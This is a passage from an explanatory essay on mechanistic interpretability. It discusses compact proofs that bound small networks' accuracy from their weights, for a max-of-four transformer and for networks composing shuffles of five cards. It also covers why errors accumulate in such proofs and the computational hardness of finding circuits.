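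An explanation can also lead readers to assume, wrongly, that whatever it leaves out doesn't matter. The three-step algorithm implies that it makes no difference whether John gives away a drink or a bone, but Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest that it sometimes does.

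## Can proof from the weights replace induction?

A network with fixed weights is a mathematical function. If we run it on every possible input, we have proved how accurate it is and don't need to infer this from a sample. For example, checking the four rows of the XOR table proves that the sum network computes XOR. A proof can also cover infinitely many inputs. If *a* and *b* are not negative and add up to at most 1, the sum network's second middle unit, ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), is 0, so the output is *a* + *b*. This follows by algebra, so it is what Hume called a relation of ideas.

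The algebra was short because we knew what the second unit does. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this observation into a way of judging explanations. They use an explanation to write a program that reads a network's weights and calculates a lower bound on its accuracy. The proof consists of a record of the program's run and a mathematical argument that the program never overstates the accuracy. A good explanation should give both a short proof and a bound close to the true accuracy. Either is easy to get alone, since a bound of 0% needs no work, and running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but makes the proof long.

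### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest number in a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one attention head and no MLP layer. On average, they got 99.92% of the 64<sup>4</sup> (about 16.8 million) possible lists right.

The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention for each increase of 1 in its value, then copies what it attends to. In the list 12, 5, 60, 58, it gives 60 about 12 times as much attention as 58 and almost none to the others, so the network outputs 60. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about one list in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

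The "cubic" proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Roughly speaking, a mixture of wrong numbers can't distort the output more than the worst of them would alone. To prove that the network is right about 12, 5, 60, 58, we only need to check lists ending in 58 that contain only 60, 58 and 12, and those that contain only 60, 58 and 5. The number of cases is then on the order of 64³ instead of 64⁴. A "sub-cubic" proof also uses the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, so it groups all sufficiently small numbers together and assumes the worst case for the group.

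| Proof | Arithmetic operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |

The proof using the most understanding gives the worst bound because shorter proofs rely more heavily on the explanation, so their bounds worsen more wherever it is inaccurate. Among proofs of the same kind, the bounds were better for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. Bounds can therefore be compared fairly only when the proofs are of similar length.

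The proof saves much more computation on longer lists. With 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2<sup>70</sup> times as much computation as training GPT-3, but the cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average. A random sample would give a better figure, but only for lists drawn the same way. The proof bounds accuracy separately for each group of lists, so we can recalculate the overall bound for someone who mostly sends, say, lists of large numbers.

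### Why small errors add up

A proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that replaces the unexplained parts with whatever values do the most damage.

Suppose one part of a network adds *y* to a score and another subtracts it, where *y* is between 0 and 10. The two always cancel. But if we bound each part separately, we have to allow for *y* = 0 in the first and *y* = 10 in the second, so the bound on the score can be off by 10. The sub-cubic proof uses an averaging trick to avoid much of this error. Without the trick, the guaranteed accuracy falls from 70% to 35%.

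Errors without a pattern are harder to deal with. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices (tables of numbers). Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix, and what remained looked like noise. In the network they studied most closely, this noise changed the difference between two attention scores by less than 1.85, which is harmless because the score rises by about 7 whenever a number increases by one. But finding the 1.85 required multiplying out the matrices, which a shorter proof is supposed to avoid. Measuring the size of each matrix separately (about 10, 4, 4 and 10) and multiplying the results takes less computation, but it led to a bound of 2,732, several times the whole difference between the scores for 0 and 63. A cleverer method gave a bound of 5.7, but its fastest version gave 97.

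The errors in the real network don't combine in the worst possible way, but a proof has to show why they don't, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation. The problem could be worse in deeper networks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to build a proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that finds features across several layers. At each layer, the bound on the previous error is multiplied by the largest factor by which that layer can magnify a difference. If every layer could double a difference, the bound would grow about a billionfold over 30 layers. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might settle for arguments about typical errors, which would give up certainty.

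### What a theorem about the weights leaves open

The mathematical part of these proofs treats the weights as real numbers, but computers round their results. Gross and colleagues describe the extra steps needed to account for rounding but leave them for later work. Even with those steps, we would need evidence that the chip works as designed.

We also need to know what inputs the network will receive. We can list every valid input when the input is four numbers from 0 to 63, but not for a chatbot. And if the proven bound is below 100%, someone who looks for failures may still find some. The cubic proof can't rule out mistakes on nearly 5% of lists, or about 790,000, although the networks get only about 13,000 wrong on average.

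Finally, someone has to choose the property to prove. The method works for any aspect of performance that people can specify formally, such as "the output is the largest number", but nobody has a formal specification of honesty or harmlessness. A proof about a measurable stand-in for honesty would have the same weakness as any other proxy task.

### Two explanations of networks that combine shuffles

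Shuffling five cards twice has the same effect as some single shuffle. There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards, so there are 14,400 ordered pairs of shuffles. Under this way of combining them, the 120 shuffles form the symmetric group S<sub>5</sub>. A network with one hidden layer can learn to output the equivalent single shuffle for every pair.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the network turns each shuffle into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. The Fourier method for modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations. For one of the two kinds of matrix that their main network used, the comparison gives each answer a score equal to the number of cards it puts in the right place, minus 1. The right answer therefore scores 4, and no other answer scores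 more than 2.

The evidence resembled that for modular addition. Two patterns that the algorithm predicts accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's 120 output scores. Removing the parts that the algorithm needs destroyed performance, while removing the rest did not reduce performance and often improved it.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recreated the same set-up and came to a different conclusion. It found that nearly every unit sorts shuffles into sets called cosets. For example, all the shuffles that move the card in place 1 to place 3 form one coset.

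Consider a unit that tests whether the card in place 1 ends up in place 5. The first shuffle takes that card to some middle place, and the second shuffle takes the card in some middle place to place 5. If these are the same place, the card ends up in place 5. The unit adds a number for each, like this:

| Middle place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the first shuffle takes the card | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
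| Where the second shuffle finds the card it takes to place 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The sum is 0 exactly when the two places match. If it is positive, the unit becomes active and lowers the scores of answers that move the card from place 1 to place 5. ReLU turns negative sums into 0, so Stander and colleagues proposed that other units with different values supply the lost information. They had tested their account with interventions, but wrote that even in such a simple setting it is "incredibly difficult" to be confident in one's conclusions.

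### Testing the explanations by proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both groups had missed. The matrices move a small set of vectors in the same way that the shuffles move cards. This explains why each unit uses only one kind of matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, and why it responds identically to all shuffles that do the same thing to its vector, as Stander and colleagues had observed.

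The new explanation also covers how the units work together. In the simplest case, there are 25 units, one for each pair of starting and final places, and all of them use the same five numbers for the middle places. A proposed answer moves five cards, and one unit tests each move. If the answer is right, the middle places match for every card, so all five units output 0. If it is wrong, at least one of the five sums isn't 0. But the five sums add up to 0, because each middle place contributes its number once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. So at least one sum must be positive, and its unit counts against the wrong answer. This argument covers all 14,400 pairs, even though ReLU discards the negative sums. It would fail if different units used different numbers.

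Real networks only approximate this scheme. Wu and colleagues' program builds an exact version of it from the network's weights and calculates how far ahead the right answer is in that version. It then calculates a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the exact version's, and counts an input as correct only if the right answer's lead is larger than that limit. A false explanation may make the resulting lower bound on accuracy too low to be useful, but it won't push the bound above the network's true accuracy.

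Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S<sub>5</sub>. Their program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, but its lower bound was 0% for about half. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force. A similar program based on cosets gave a bound of 0% for every network. They couldn't get a useful bound from Chughtai and colleagues' explanation either, because it doesn't specify how the ReLU units multiply matrices.

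The researchers examined the failures and found that 45 of the 100 networks didn't fit their explanation. Some used different numbers in different units, and others lacked some of the necessary pairs. Excluding these networks raises the average bound from 50.4% to 91.7%, but the researchers identified them by investigating poor bounds, so the second figure isn't an independent test. They claim to understand only about half of the networks. All 100 had the properties that the two earlier research groups described, so checking for those properties alone would not have shown which networks fit the explanation.

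Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset explanation could not fit, and got results in the same direction. The interventions were therefore weak evidence for that explanation, and the proof was a harder test. But failing to get a good bound isn't strong evidence against an explanation. The cosets are really there, and Wu and colleagues admit that their coset program may have been more pessimistic than necessary.

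### Would another explanation have given the same bound?

A tight bound doesn't show that an explanation is the only one. If any output above one half counts as 1, we can prove that the sum network computes XOR using either the not-both algorithm or the counting algorithm. Checking every input by brute force gives a perfect bound without any explanation.

Wu and colleagues call a tight bound "strong positive evidence". That seems right when the proof is much shorter than brute force, because a badly mistaken account of the weights would be unlikely to allow such a proof. But the bound shows only that the explanation captures enough structure to guarantee the right answers. A proof can ignore a part of the network that normally contributes, provided the rest is strong enough to produce the right answer without it.

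*Evaluating Explanations* recommends compact proofs because they measure accuracy and simplicity together. If two explanations give equally good bounds, we could prefer the one with the shorter proof. But van Fraassen would say that a shorter proof is a reason to use an explanation, not to believe it. A proof's length also depends on which mathematical shortcuts people have found.

Wu and colleagues showed that the matrix and coset descriptions of the shuffling networks are compatible, so the choice between them matters less than it first seemed. Researchers have continued to use both. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* extends the idea of cosets to approximate cosets, so that the same terms can describe networks for modular addition and for shuffles. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies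 how training leads to the basic matrices.

### Finding a circuit in the first place

Researchers have to find an explanation before they can turn it into a proof. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, so any of 2<sup>144</sup> (about 2 × 10<sup>43</sup>) sets of heads might be the circuit for a given behaviour. A clever method might rule out most of these sets at once, but there are good reasons to doubt that any method is fast for every network.

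We can build AND, OR and NOT from ReLU units, so a network can compute any logical formula. To check that an empty circuit, which always outputs 0, matches such a network on every input, we have to check that the formula is never true. No known method does this quickly for all formulas, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many versions of the search for circuits are intractable, in some cases even if we accept approximate answers. They also proved that some less ambitious questions are tractable. Their hardness results concern the worst case, and trained networks may be easier. Existing programs, for example, solve many large logic problems from industry even though such problems are hard in the worst case.

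*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses tools from neural network verification to find circuits with guarantees over a continuous range of inputs. Such a guarantee holds only within that range. In the sum network, for example, the first middle unit alone gives the same output as the whole network whenever *a* and *b* are not negative and add up to at most 1. At (1, 1), however, the unit alone gives 2 and the whole network gives 0.

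The compact proofs described here cover only tiny networks. Wu and colleagues' networks have one hidden layer, and Gross and colleagues' transformers have one layer and represent each number with a list of only 32 values. Gross and colleagues say it is an open question whether their approach can work for large models, and they think the answer largely depends on whether researchers can understand such models well enough. Their results suggest another obstacle, because even a good explanation leaves small errors, and a proof about a deep network would have to show that these errors don't grow. For now, anyone who wants to predict how a language model will respond to new prompts has to rely on samples and on assumptions about how the new prompts resemble the sampled ones.
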